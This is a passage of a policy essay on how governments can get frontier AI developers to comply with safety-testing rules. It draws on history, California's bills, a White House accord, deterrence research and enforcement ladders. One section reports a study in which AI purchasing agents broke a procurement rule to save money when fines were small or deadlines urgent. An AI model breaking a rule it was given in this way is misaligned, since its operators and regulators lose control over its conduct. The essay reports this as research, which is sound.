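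About 140 scientists, a few lawyers and a group of journalists met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. Some scientists opposed any rules. On the third evening the lawyers explained that universities and researchers could face lawsuits if a laboratory worker fell ill, which many in the audience hadn't considered. The organisers wrote a statement overnight, and a large majority accepted it the next day. The statement replaced the moratorium with precautions matched to each experiment's estimated danger. Riskier work would need a more secure laboratory and weakened bacteria that couldn't survive outside it. Scientists would still postpone the most dangerous experiments.

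The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned this approach into detailed guidelines in June 1976. The guidelines set four levels of laboratory security and covered only institutions that received NIH money. Congress considered several bills to extend them to everyone else but passed none.

Companies mostly followed the guidelines anyway, including Genentech, which Boyer had co-founded two months before the guidelines appeared. From 1980 the NIH confidentially reviewed plans that companies volunteered, and the drug maker Eli Lilly sought approval through this review before making insulin in large quantities. The NIH's main penalty was withdrawing grants, which these companies had never received, so that penalty doesn't explain why they complied.

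Their conduct still doesn't prove that they had adopted the biologists' norm, because a company that ignored the guidelines might have pushed Congress into passing a stricter law and would have had a weak defence in court after an accident. Genentech also escaped the strictest requirements, which applied to genes copied from human cells, because it built its human insulin gene from chemicals. Those requirements forced a rival team from Harvard to take its work to a high-security laboratory in England in 1978. Some university scientists broke the guidelines too. In 1977 a laboratory in San Francisco used a piece of bacterial DNA before the NIH had certified it, then destroyed the material and repeated the work with approved DNA.

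### Who was missing at Asilomar

The organisers of the Asilomar conference kept biological weapons and the genetic modification of people off the agenda. The historians Susan Wright and Sheldon Krimsky have criticised this choice, arguing that the scientists kept control of the rules by treating recombinant DNA as a problem of laboratory accidents, a technical question that they were best placed to answer. Senator Edward Kennedy complained in 1975 that scientists alone had decided to impose the moratorium and to lift it.

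The organisers could reply that they had only a few days, and that a meeting about the whole future of genetics would have agreed on nothing. A narrow question also made the rules easier for biologists to accept. But people who lived near the laboratories, whom an accident could have harmed, had no part in the decision.

Residents of Cambridge, Massachusetts, soon demanded one. In 1976 Harvard planned a more secure laboratory for recombinant DNA, and the mayor, Alfred Vellucci, attacked the plan. The city council paused the riskier research and appointed a panel of residents, none of them experts in the field. After months of hearings, the panel recommended letting the research go ahead with slightly stricter precautions than the NIH required. The city made these rules law in 1977 and applied them to companies as well as universities. Involving residents delayed the scientists by several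 months, but it produced rules they could accept and closed the gap that Congress had left.

This suggests a way to answer the same criticism of an AI rule. Developers could advise on which tests detect a dangerous ability, while a panel with no stake in the industry decides how much danger is acceptable. Halden's biologists know more than the panel about testing, but that gives them no special right to decide how much danger is acceptable for people who live downwind.

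### Why self-restraint was possible

The biologists had advantages that AI developers only partly share. Few laboratories could do the experiments in 1974, and their leaders had often trained together and read the same journals. Each laboratory therefore knew that its rivals had read the letter too, as with the public announcement in the testing game. The signatories gave up their own experiments first, which made their motives easier to trust.

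Frontier AI also involves few organisations, and its researchers often move between them. The July letter on pacing AI development shows that some of these researchers want to act together. But open-weight developers outside this small group can modify a powerful model cheaply and may not care what its researchers think.

The biologists' rules had force because the NIH paid for much of the research and could stop paying. A university had to worry that one reckless experiment would put all its grants at risk. AI companies get most of their money from investors and customers, who seldom make it conditional on a safety test. Governments have other leverage, including contracts and access to markets, but using it tends to feel more like a threat than like the conditions a scientist accepts when applying for a grant.

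Commercial pressure was also weak when the moratorium began. Biologists who waited seven months risked losing a discovery to a rival, but almost none had a product to sell. Halden could lose most of its customers during a similar delay. In terms of the testing game, the biologists were probably better off waiting if everyone else did, while an AI lab might still gain by going ahead.

The NIH also began relaxing its guidelines in 1978, after years of experiments had caused no known epidemic. AI models, by contrast, are becoming more capable, so a developer that accepts a modest rule today has reason to expect a stricter one later.

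### Two California bills

In a more recent case, California state senator Scott Wiener wrote two bills aimed at preventing catastrophes caused by the most powerful models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the first, SB 1047, in September 2024 and signed the second, SB 53, exactly a year later.

| | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Above 10²⁶ FLOP and $100 million in training costs | Above 10²⁶ FLOP, with heavier duties for large companies |
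| Central duty | Take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm | Publish a safety framework and follow it |
| Control over models | Full shutdown capability; no release if the risk was unreasonable | None |
| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | None |
| Drafting | Wiener worked with AI safety groups and made late changes for industry | Wiener drew on a report by experts whom the governor had appointed |
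| Main argument | Developers should prevent disasters and answer for them | The public should be able to see and check what developers do |
| Anthropic's position | Asked for changes, then said the benefits probably outweighed the costs | Endorsed the bill |
| OpenAI's position | Opposed | Opposed |

Opponents of SB 1047 included Meta, Google, Andreessen Horowitz and several Democratic members of Congress. Open-source developers feared that they would be liable for what strangers did with their models. Legislators removed a proposed new agency and the threat of perjury charges for false safety statements, but most of the large companies still opposed the bill. In his veto message, Newsom objected that the bill focused on a model's size and cost and ignored whether anyone used the model in a high-risk setting, but he didn't reject regulation itself.

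Newsom then asked a group of experts for advice. One of its leaders, the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, had publicly opposed SB 1047. The group published a draft report in March 2025, invited comments and released the final *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June. The report's emphasis on disclosure, reporting and whistleblower protection shaped the amendments that Wiener made to SB 53 in July. Critics of the first bill could therefore see some of their objections reflected in the second, as procedural justice theorists recommend.

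A fairer process may explain the softer opposition to SB 53, but so could any of several other changes. The bill required much less, so a company that hated the shutdown duty and the annual audits could prefer it without feeling more respected. Large developers had published safety frameworks by then, partly because of promises they made at an international summit in Seoul in May 2024. Companies also had less hope of avoiding all regulation, because the EU was finishing its own code and the US Senate had just rejected a proposed ban on state AI laws by 99 votes to 1.

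Whether a bill became law also doesn't show whether developers would comply with it. A governor's decision to sign depends on votes, donors and ambitions as well as on developers' norms. SB 1047 never took effect, so nobody knows whether companies would have tested more under it or defied it. OpenAI opposed both bills and later asked for a stronger version of the one that became law, so its public position probably reflected more than how Wiener had consulted it.

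A drafter could separate some of these causes with an experiment that shows researchers at several companies the same testing duty, telling half that a panel including developers wrote it and the other half that legislators wrote it alone. Any difference in their willingness to comply would come from the process. The experiment would measure only intentions, but comparing the two bills can't show how the process affects even those.

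### The White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence takes participation further, because the head of a company it governs reportedly wrote the first draft. President Trump agreed to it on 29 September 2026 with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) traces the idea to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. *'This is a start': Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) adds that Zuckerberg circulated a draft before a lunch at the White House, and that Nvidia's Jensen Huang helped win support among the guests. Two people told Politico that Huang and administration officials also helped shape the text. The heads of Microsoft and Amazon attended the lunch, but their companies didn't sign.

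The one-page Accord's main promises are controls that monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, staff with enough power to stop models from hacking other systems, outside assessment, and a board committee to review progress (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but nobody announced a way to enforce it. He told reporters that the companies are "going to be policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*).

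Meta had refused to sign the EU's code, even though companies could comment on the drafts. Its enthusiasm for the Accord is consistent with the idea that people accept rules they help to write, but it is equally consistent with Meta preferring a one-page agreement without penalties to a detailed code backed by a regulator.

The second possibility risks capture, in which a rule comes to serve the companies it should restrain. Before the Accord, *Washington's two AI regulator options are both industry-run* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the administration was considering two kinds of AI regulator, both run by industry. The vice president praised this general approach at the Accord's launch, and *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that he preferred working with AI companies to regulating them. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman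 Klein Center told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the risks (quoted in Duball).

Supporters can answer that a modest agreement in September was better than a strict bill that Congress would never pass. Zuckerberg called the Accord "a start". Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to give the Accord legal force. If the companies got used to auditors before a law required them, the Accord would resemble the gradual tightening that works best in Acemoglu and Jackson's model.

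Theoretical work also supports starting with promises. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models two developers racing for a large prize. A developer that skips precautions moves faster but may lose everything in a disaster. If skipping them makes a developer 1.5 times as fast, both would do better by being careful whenever the risk of disaster is above about 33 per cent, but they still tend to rush when it is below about 78 per cent.

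In that middle range, a voluntary promise with punishment for anyone who broke it produced more careful behaviour than punishment alone. Developers who openly declined to promise went unpunished, so the arrangement didn't suppress risk-taking when the danger was low. But the model is a poor guide to biological weapons because it includes only the developers' gains and losses. At a 20 per cent risk of disaster, rushing counts as the better outcome in the model, and the public might reasonably disagree. The model also supports the Accord only if companies are penalised for breaking their promises. The Accord sets no such penalty, although a state could sue a company that misled the public about what it was doing.

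The government's tone became harsher after the signing. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the government's AI task force told companies in October to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". None of the six signatories is known to have withdrawn in response. This is weak evidence against a boomerang effect, because the companies had much to lose by offending the White House and the task force was asking them to keep a promise that carried no fixed penalty.

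On 3 December the White House published dates for the promises, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets out:

- By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls.
- By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee.

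These dates make the Accord easier to test, because outsiders can count how many companies meet them. But a company can hire an auditor without letting it see anything important, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Six signed contracts on New Year's Eve would therefore show only that the companies keep simple promises. There would be stronger evidence of a new norm if an auditor chose its own tests, found a serious problem and published it, and the company delayed a release as a result. If all six audits are favourable and nobody outside can examine them, capture or symbolic compliance is the more likely explanation.

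Independent auditors will be hard to find. The American steamboat law of 1838 barred anyone with a financial interest in building the boats from inspecting them. Most people who understood steamboats had such an interest, so judges sometimes appointed inspectors with doubtful qualifications. The law also required inspectors to check for sound hulls and safe boilers but did not define either, and standards varied from place to place. Congress specified the tests in 1852 and created a central inspection service in 1871. AI auditing could face the same shortage of independent experts, since many of the people who know how to test a frontier model have worked for a company that makes one.

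The public has an even smaller role in these arrangements. A separate federal framework, led by the National Security Agency, governs how companies give the government early access to their models. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) criticised the framework's secrecy, and ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) argued that Congress needed to see it before writing a law. OpenAI's Chris Lehane had welcomed the order behind the framework, but Fortune (2026) also quotes him asking for safety rules from "democratic institutions", with technical expertise and "broad stakeholder input".

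Openness affects how much developers resist a rule, as well as how democratic the rule is. A start-up or open-weight developer that never saw a draft can easily believe that the six signatories wrote the Accord to suit themselves. If Congress later made it binding on everyone, the companies that had no say in it would have the best excuse for defying it. A drafter who negotiates with large developers could reduce this risk by publishing each draft, recording who asked for each change, and including smaller developers and independent experts in the negotiations from the beginning.

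### One testing duty in two wordings

The text of a rule can also give reasons and leave developers some choice. Here is Halden's testing duty as a command:

> Developers must not release a covered model until they have tested it for the ability to help make a biological weapon and published the results. They must use the methods in Schedule A. The regulator will allow no exceptions.

The second version keeps the duty to test and publish but explains it and opens up the method:

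> Nobody can recall a model's weights after release, and a model that helps someone make a biological weapon could lead to many deaths. A developer shall therefore test a covered model for that ability and publish the results before releasing it. The developer may use the methods in Schedule A or others that detect the ability at least as well. If the regulator rejects a method, it shall give written reasons within 14 days.

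The table shows what research predicts if the penalties are the same.

| Likely result | Command | Reasons and choice | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | Slightly more | Slightly less | Individuals in experiments |
| Opinion of the tests | Worse where Schedule A replaces trusted tools | Better, because developers can keep those tools | Consumers in Miami, by analogy |
| Legitimacy of the regulator | Lower | Higher, if the reasons are convincing | Mostly correlations among individuals |
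| Knowing what rivals will do | Easier | Harder, because methods differ | Coordination theory |
| Symbolic compliance | Harder if Schedule A is good | Easier if the regulator can't judge other methods | Websites under the GDPR, by analogy |
| Tests actually run | No reliable prediction | No reliable prediction | No direct study of developers |

The quality of the reason matters more as the duty becomes more demanding. In an experiment that Ellen Langer and colleagues published in 1978, a researcher asked people at a library photocopier to let her go first. When she had five pages to copy, 60 per cent agreed without an explanation, 94 per cent agreed when she said she was in a rush, and 93 per cent agreed when she gave the empty reason that she had to make copies. With 20 pages, only the real reason helped: 42 per cent agreed when she said she was in a rush, compared with 24 per cent when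 she gave the empty reason or none. Weeks of testing are a much bigger request than a few minutes at a photocopier, so a preamble about "responsible innovation" is unlikely to persuade Halden's engineers.

Letting developers choose their own method creates more work for the regulator. Halden could propose a weak method and argue for months that it was as good as Schedule A. The second wording should therefore also require a developer that uses its own method to run a short common test, so that the regulator could compare Halden's results with its rivals'.

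## Setting penalties and responding to open refusal

Some developers will still refuse to follow a testing law after the state has explained it and offered a choice of methods, so the law needs penalties. If a fine is too small, developers may see it as the price of skipping the tests. But a fine that looks vindictive can win sympathy for the company.

### What a breach costs

The economist Gary Becker set out the standard theory of deterrence in 1968. A company that thinks only about money will break a rule when

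gain from the breach > chance of a penalty × size of the penalty

Suppose Halden has just over $500 million in annual revenue and would gain $4 million by skipping the tests and launching two weeks early. If its state copied SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation, Halden would still gain $3 million even if the state caught every breach. If the state caught only one breach in four, the penalty would have to exceed $16 million to make testing the cheaper choice.

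A company of Halden's size earns $1 million in about 18 hours. One with $20 billion in annual revenue earns it in 26 minutes, so a fixed maximum penalty has the least effect on the largest developers. Penalties for several violations can add up, but the three that the Midas Project alleged against OpenAI would cost at most $3 million.

Stan puts the EU's maximum fine at 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €500 million or more, that is about 11 days' revenue. If Halden risked a fine of $15 million, a 27 per cent chance of paying it would cancel out the $4 million gain. But regulators seldom impose the maximum, so Halden's managers would probably assume a smaller fine.

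The chance of detection depends partly on staff. The unit responsible had 36 people when the Commission's enforcement powers began in August 2026, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). If they had to watch 30 models, there would be little more than one person per model. In Becker's formula, doubling the chance of detection deters a company as much as doubling the fine. A drafter worried about resistance might prefer hiring more inspectors to raising fines, since hiring doesn't make the punishment look harsher.

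Fines reduce many ordinary offences. Bar-Ilan and Sacerdote (2001), in *The Response to Fines and Probability of Detection*, found that drivers ran far fewer red lights when either the fine or the chance of detection rose. Drivers with convictions for violent or property crimes ran more red lights than others but responded just as strongly to a higher fine.

A company can also lose more than the fine. If a public finding against Halden would cost it $20 million in contracts on top of a $1 million fine, a one-in-four chance of detection gives it an expected loss of $5.25 million. That is more than it gains from launching early, so the law deters it. But this depends on customers disapproving of the breach. If Halden refuses openly and its customers admire it for that, most of the deterrent disappears.

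### When a fine looks like a price

A fine can also change how people think about the act it punishes. Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine is a Price*, studied ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, where some parents collected their children late and a teacher had to stay behind. For four weeks the researchers only counted late arrivals. They then fined parents at six randomly chosen centres 10 shekels (about $2.70) per child for arriving at least ten minutes late. They removed the fine after twelve weeks and kept counting for another four.

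| Average late arrivals per centre each week | Before the fine | During the fine | After the fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres with a fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres without one | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Lateness roughly doubled where parents were fined for it, and it stayed high after the fine ended. One explanation is that parents stopped seeing lateness as an imposition on the teacher and started seeing it as a service they could buy. Gneezy and Rustichini emphasise another explanation, that the fine gave parents information. The contract had specified no penalty for lateness, so parents may have feared something serious, such as losing their place. Once the centre announced a small fine, they had reason to believe that nothing worse would happen.

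Halden's managers could learn something similar from a law with a low maximum fine. Before the law, they might have worried that an untested release would lead to lawsuits, lost contracts or a total ban. If they now assume the state will never do more than fine them $1 million, skipping the tests could feel safer than it did before.

The day-care result doesn't show that fines generally backfire. Gneezy and Rustichini say they don't expect the same effect every time, and that a very large fine would probably have stopped the lateness. But they found the same pattern when they repeated the study in ten centres (*The Second Day-Care Center Study*, 2005). This time they also recorded each family's behaviour, and lateness increased most among families that had often been late before the fine.

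Other researchers later described the day-care situation in an online survey. Respondents said they would be late less often if there were a fine, and expected to return to their old habits once it ended. But survey respondents may not accurately predict what they would do at the end of a busy working day.

Kornhauser, Lu and Tontrup (2019), in *Testing a Fine is a Price in the Lab*, found a possible reason for the mixed results. They paid people in advance to do a task. Anyone who didn't do it left a partner with extra work, and the experiment varied how much that person then owed. Average performance was the same with no payment, a low payment or one in proportion to the extra work. But people who generally cared about others performed worse when they could compensate the partner, while more selfish people performed better. When the money went to the experimenter instead, the people who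 cared about others complied more, apparently because they could no longer see the payment as a fair exchange with the partner.

A drafter can use this finding when deciding what to call a payment and where the money goes. A "non-testing fee" that funded safety research would let Halden treat the fee as making up for the missing tests. A penalty paid into the state's general budget, under a rule stating clearly that the company must still run the tests, would be harder to mistake for the price of skipping them.

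A late fee worked much better in the French town of Asnières-sur-Seine. Deschamps and Pénin (2014), in *La construction d'une sanction*, report that late pick-ups at the town's 32 children's centres fell from about 159 a month in 2012 to 96 in 2013, a drop of nearly 40 per cent. The town had consulted parents before setting the fine, and justified it by the trouble that lateness caused staff. The mayor complained that one parent had been seen shopping before arriving an hour late. The fine rose with the length of the delay and the family's income, and the town could exclude a child as a last resort.

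The study compares one year with the year before, so other changes may have contributed. It also can't separate the effect of consulting parents from that of a better-designed fine. But the town removed both possible reasons for the failure of the Haifa fine. Parents knew that paying didn't make lateness acceptable and that something worse than the fine could follow.

### Fines and AI purchasing agents

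A company may hand some compliance decisions to AI agents, which could also treat a fine as a cost. Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, tested twelve models as purchasing assistants in a simulated company. Each model had instructions to keep costs down and to follow a state rule that purchases over $1,000 must come from suppliers with an environmental certificate. It then had to choose a printer toner supplier. The cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200, and the cheapest uncertified one charged $2,800. The researchers ran each condition 25 times.

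When the prompt stated the rule as a requirement and mentioned no fine, Google's Gemini 3 Flash chose a certified supplier every time. Its compliance fell to 34 per cent when the prompt added that an audit was unlikely and the fine was $2,400. Compliance returned to 100 per cent when an audit was likely and the fine was $7,200. Breaking the rule saved $2,400, so these choices match Becker's formula closely.

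The paper's introduction says compliance fell substantially across all the models, but its results show that five of the twelve still complied every time under the small fine. Some of the other drops were too small to be reliable with 25 trials. The prompt introduced the fine and the weak enforcement together, so the experiment can't show which of them changed Gemini's choices.

Other pressures had larger effects. The researchers also tried describing the rule only as an environmental regulation that the state had enacted for such purchases. With that wording and the small fine, an urgent deadline cut every model's compliance to 9 per cent or less. News that another company had paid a fine raised compliance for some models, including xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast, which went from 8 to 92 per cent.

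These results don't show how human developers behave. They matter if Halden lets an agent decide which safety tests to run before a launch, when there is nearly always a deadline. The company could leave the size of the fine out of the agent's instructions and require a person to approve any decision to skip a test. Reviewing the agent's explanations would also help, because the models mentioned the rule in 96 per cent of cases where they broke it.

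### Suing people who shared music

The American record industry tried heavy penalties against many people who mostly didn't think they were doing anything wrong. In September 2003 it sued 261 people for sharing songs online, according to EFF (2008), a digital rights group that opposed the campaign. It had sued about 35,000 by December 2008, when it announced the end of the lawsuits. The Los Angeles Times' *Music industry stops suing song swappers* reports that almost all of them settled, for about $3,500 on average, and that the industry spent more on lawyers than it received.

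The penalty was large, but few people had to pay it. If 20 million Americans shared music during those years, the chance of being sued was under 0.2 per cent and the average cost per sharer was about $6. The few cases that reached a jury produced enormous awards. In 2009 a jury ordered Jammie Thomas-Rasset, a mother of four from Minnesota, to pay $1.92 million for sharing 24 songs, although the courts later reduced the amount. Such awards made the industry look cruel but did little to increase anyone else's chance of being sued.

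The lawsuits had some effect at first. *The Decline of Online Piracy* (Quintais and Poort, 2019) describes research that tracked more than 2,000 people before and after the industry announced its campaign. Most of the heavy sharers cut the number of files they shared, typically by 90 per cent, and the lighter ones by two-thirds. Those who kept sharing began to share more again after a court made it harder for the industry to learn their names. Some of the others may have moved to services that the researchers couldn't see.

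Harsh enforcement may also have hardened opinion against copyright. In *Copyright Backlash*, Depoorter, Van Hiel and Vanneste (2011) surveyed 404 students who had downloaded music illegally. Severe sanctions had a modest deterrent effect but increased hostility to copyright among frequent downloaders. Students who faced severe sanctions also planned to download more than those who faced moderate ones. The backlash was strongest among those who already downloaded the most, so an average across all the students would understate it. However, the students may not have acted on their plans.

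In a later experiment, a threatening anti-piracy message cut women's intention to pirate by more than half but increased men's, according to the University of Portsmouth's *Digital piracy research reveals surprising gender differences*. An average could hide this difference too. People who most approved of piracy changed their intentions the most.

A Swedish law of April 2009 is a clearer case of conduct changing while norms stayed the same. The law made it easier for copyright owners to identify file-sharers, and internet traffic fell by 18 per cent over the next six months. *Intellectual Property Law Compliance in Europe* reports surveys of about a thousand young people, who shared fewer files six months after the law than three months before it, but whose social norms about sharing hadn't changed. Quintais and Poort add that most of the law's effects faded after about six months. A regulator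 that saw only the first fall in traffic could easily have concluded that the law had changed people's minds.

### The number that spread after takedown demands

In 2007 an attempt to suppress a short piece of text produced an unusually clear boomerang effect. Film and technology companies had encrypted high-definition discs, and in February someone published a key that helped to break the encryption. The key was a number that fits on one line. In April the organisation that managed the encryption began sending websites legal demands to remove the key.

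Digg, a site where users voted for news stories, agreed on 1 May and began deleting posts and closing accounts. Its users responded by filling the front page with the number. People hid it in pictures, sang it and printed it on T-shirts. Digg's founder then announced that the site would stop deleting it, whatever the consequences. By the end of the week, a Google search found almost 700,000 pages with the number.

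Many of these people can't have wanted to copy films. The Tech's *In Web Uproar, DVD Antipiracy Code Spreads Wildly* (2007) points out that using the key required specialised software and some technical skill. They were objecting to the attempt to ban a number, and they could join in with almost no effort or risk. Princeton CITP's *Digg Users Revolt Over AACS Key* (2007) concludes that those who govern a site like Digg depend on their users' consent.

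An AI regulator could face the same reaction if it tried to suppress a short prompt that gets around a model's safeguards. A public takedown order would confirm that the prompt works and make copying it an easy form of protest. Privately asking the developer to fix the weakness would be safer. The comparison is much weaker for model weights, which are far too large to spread this way.

### What legal music services changed

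Illegal music sharing later declined in several countries, and Quintais and Poort attribute the decline mainly to affordable legal services. Google, which had a commercial interest in copyright law, funded their research, but several earlier studies they review support the same explanation.

In a 2010 Swedish survey, 56 per cent of those who had cut their illegal downloading gave the music service Spotify as a reason, and 34 per cent gave the new law. In the Netherlands, music piracy fell between 2008 and 2012 while piracy of films and television nearly doubled. People could use Spotify for music but had no equally good service for films. When the American network NBC removed its programmes from Apple's iTunes store in December 2007, piracy of those programmes rose 11.4 per cent.

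The record industry argued that its lawsuits had limited piracy while the legal market grew. That may be partly true, since fear of a lawsuit could have led some people to pay. Copyright owners nevertheless moved from punishing individuals to sending warnings through internet providers (Depoorter and Van Hiel, 2015, *Copyright Alert Enforcement*).

Frontier developers are easier to monitor than the millions of people who shared music files, so a regulator doesn't have to make an example of a few. People who modify open-weight models at home are more like the file-sharers, and suing a handful of them for huge sums would probably anger the rest without frightening them much. Making compliance easy could reduce defiance in both groups, as Spotify drew listeners away from piracy by making legal music easy to get. The state could run a testing service that gave small developers a result within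 a week at little cost, then penalise those who still refused to use it.

### A ladder from persuasion to sanctions

*Responsive Regulation* (1992), by Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite, combines help with punishment in a pyramid of enforcement. At the wide base, where most cases should end, officials explain the rule and try to persuade the company to follow it. If that fails, they send a warning, then impose a fine, then bring criminal charges. At the top, they suspend or cancel the company's licence.

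The regulator moves to harsher penalties when the company refuses to cooperate and eases off when the company puts things right. Ayres and Braithwaite expect this to work because companies contain people with different motives. Starting with persuasion avoids insulting managers who wanted to do the right thing, and the later steps deal with those who were only calculating their own advantage. A severe maximum penalty matters even if officials hardly ever use it, because it gives a company a reason to take a polite request seriously. If the harshest penalty were a fine capped at $1 million, the regulator would have very little to threaten.

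France used a similar sequence against illegal downloading from 2009. A person received two warnings before a judge could suspend their internet connection. Quintais and Poort report that the authority sent about three million emails and 330,000 letters between 2010 and 2014, and that these warnings appear to have reduced infringement. Sales of songs on iTunes rose by 22.5 per cent compared with other countries. But most of that increase came before the law took its final form, and a publicity campaign ran at the same time, so the warnings may explain only part of the increase.

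Karen Yeung, a legal scholar, worries that the pyramid can be unfair, because two companies that commit the same breach can receive different penalties if one has a better attitude. Robert Baldwin and Julia Black argued in *Really Responsive Regulation* (2008) that regulators often lack the staff and information to judge how a company is responding. They also point out that competition or a company's culture may influence its behaviour more than the regulator does.

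Their most serious objection for AI is that a regulator facing a catastrophic risk may not have time to start with mild measures and escalate. Officials have more time with a hosted model, but if Halden is about to publish the weights of an untested model, it could finish the upload before they have sent a friendly explanation and then a warning letter. In that case, they should first ask a court for a temporary order and try to persuade Halden while the order is in force.

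### When a developer refuses in public

Suppose Halden's chief executive announces that the company will launch a hosted model next month without the tests, arguing that governments have no right to license research. Other developers will watch how the state reacts. A regulator could use the ladder as follows.

| Step | What the regulator does | Reason to move on |
|---|---|---|
| Explain | Meets Halden's engineers as well as its lawyers, describes what the tests look for and publishes a short version | Halden understands the duty and still refuses |
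| Offer an equivalent | Accepts tests by an independent laboratory under a confidentiality agreement, with a fixed deadline | Halden rejects the offer or misses the deadline |
| Seek a ruling | Asks a court to decide quickly whether the law is valid and applies to the model | Halden loses and still refuses |
| Escalate | Imposes a daily penalty, then asks the court to take the model offline | Halden runs the tests, and the penalties stop |

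The early conversations should establish what Halden objects to. If it fears that a rival will learn its secrets, a confidentiality agreement may solve the problem. If the chief executive rejects any government role in research, no change to the tests will satisfy him, but the engineers may still be willing to run them. A threat during these conversations could make things worse if he is already angry, as happened with some emotional managers in the Australian nursing-home study.

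If the regulator offers alternative tests to a developer that refuses the required ones, developers that have already complied may conclude that they can get better terms by refusing in public. The regulator can limit this risk by requiring the alternative tests to detect the same dangers and by offering them to every developer on the same day. It should also refuse to bargain over whether testing happens.

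Seeking a court ruling causes delay, but like a right of appeal, it makes open refusal look less principled. If Halden wins, the state learns that part of the law was invalid before punishing anyone under it. If Halden loses and still refuses to comply, customers and researchers who sympathised with its legal argument have less reason to support it.

The final penalty should grow for as long as the refusal lasts. At $200,000 a day, Halden would lose its $4 million gain after 20 days. A daily penalty can start small, and Halden can stop it at any time by running the tests, so it looks less like revenge than a single large fine does. It is also harder to treat as the price of refusing, because the total keeps rising until Halden complies. The law should set a point at which officials must go back to court, so that a very rich company can't keep paying indefinitely.

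Nobody has tested this sequence on a frontier developer that openly broke a safety law. The support for it comes from theory and from evidence on other regulated organisations and the parents in Asnières-sur-Seine.

### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

A 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon shows how a penalty that looks like retaliation can help a company that refuses. The dispute was over how the government could use AI, not a safety rule for developers. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

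Courts disagreed about the penalty. In August a federal court in California ruled that a designation under one law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a different law. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

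Before the designation, the Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed about contract terms, and the Pentagon could have bought its AI from someone else. By using a power meant for suppliers that endanger national security, it gave Anthropic a second and more sympathetic argument, which was that the government was punishing the company for its views. One court agreed. More than 30 employees of Anthropic's competitors OpenAI and Google signed a brief supporting it. They may already have shared its concerns about weapons and surveillance, so their support doesn't prove that the penalty changed anyone's mind.

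The dispute also made it easier to suspect that the Commerce Department had another motive when it restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June. A regulator that enforces a real safety rule may face the same suspicion if its government has recently attacked the company for something else.

To avoid this, Halden's state could publish its scale of penalties before any breach occurs and keep elected politicians out of individual decisions. The written decision against Halden should rely only on the missing tests and leave out what its chief executive said about the governor. The state could best answer a charge of retaliation by showing that it had imposed an equal penalty on a company that praised the law and then skipped the tests.

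## Judging whether a rule was obeyed, evaded or defied

Halden's state has to find out what each company did so that it can impose equal penalties for equal breaches. It also has to find out why, so that it can decide whether to rewrite the law. If Halden skipped a test, it is likely to say the test was useless, even if it skipped the test to launch early. The state should improve the test if Halden skipped it for being useless, but should probably raise the penalty if Halden wanted to launch early.

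### Avoiding a law and changing it

In 2003 the legal scholar Tim Wu described two ways for a company to reduce the burden of a law. The company can avoid the law, either by finding a legal way to get the same result or by making a breach harder to detect. Or it can try to change the law, mainly by lobbying. Wu was writing about file-sharing software, whose designers built networks on which copyright law was hard to enforce.

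In *Anti-Regulatory AI*, Yew and Judge (2025) argue that AI companies use safety and privacy techniques both to protect users and to escape legal duties. One example is federated learning, which trains a model on users' own devices so that the company never collects the raw data. In a 2021 consultation on the AI Act, Google asked the EU to prioritize such privacy techniques. It added that using them would make it hard to show that training data met the draft Act's requirements, or to give officials direct access to the data.

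Yew and Judge compare companies' own safety testing to backburning, in which firefighters burn a strip of land to stop a wildfire from spreading. A company that tests its models under its own policy can argue that a legal duty is unnecessary. OpenAI told officials in 2023 that the science of evaluating AI risks was "nascent", and Anthropic gave this as a reason in 2024 "not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". Yet both companies rely on evaluations in their safety frameworks to decide which safeguards a model needs.

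Yew and Judge work from public statements and documents. These show that a safety practice can help a company head off regulation, but not that the company adopted it for that reason. They also accept that such practices may still protect people.

### Uber and the business of changing the law

For some companies, changing the law is part of the business. The legal scholars Elizabeth Pollman and Jordan Barry called this "regulatory entrepreneurship" in a 2017 article. Such a company often starts in a legal grey area, grows until officials hesitate to ban it, and then asks its customers to pressure politicians. Uber was one of their main examples.

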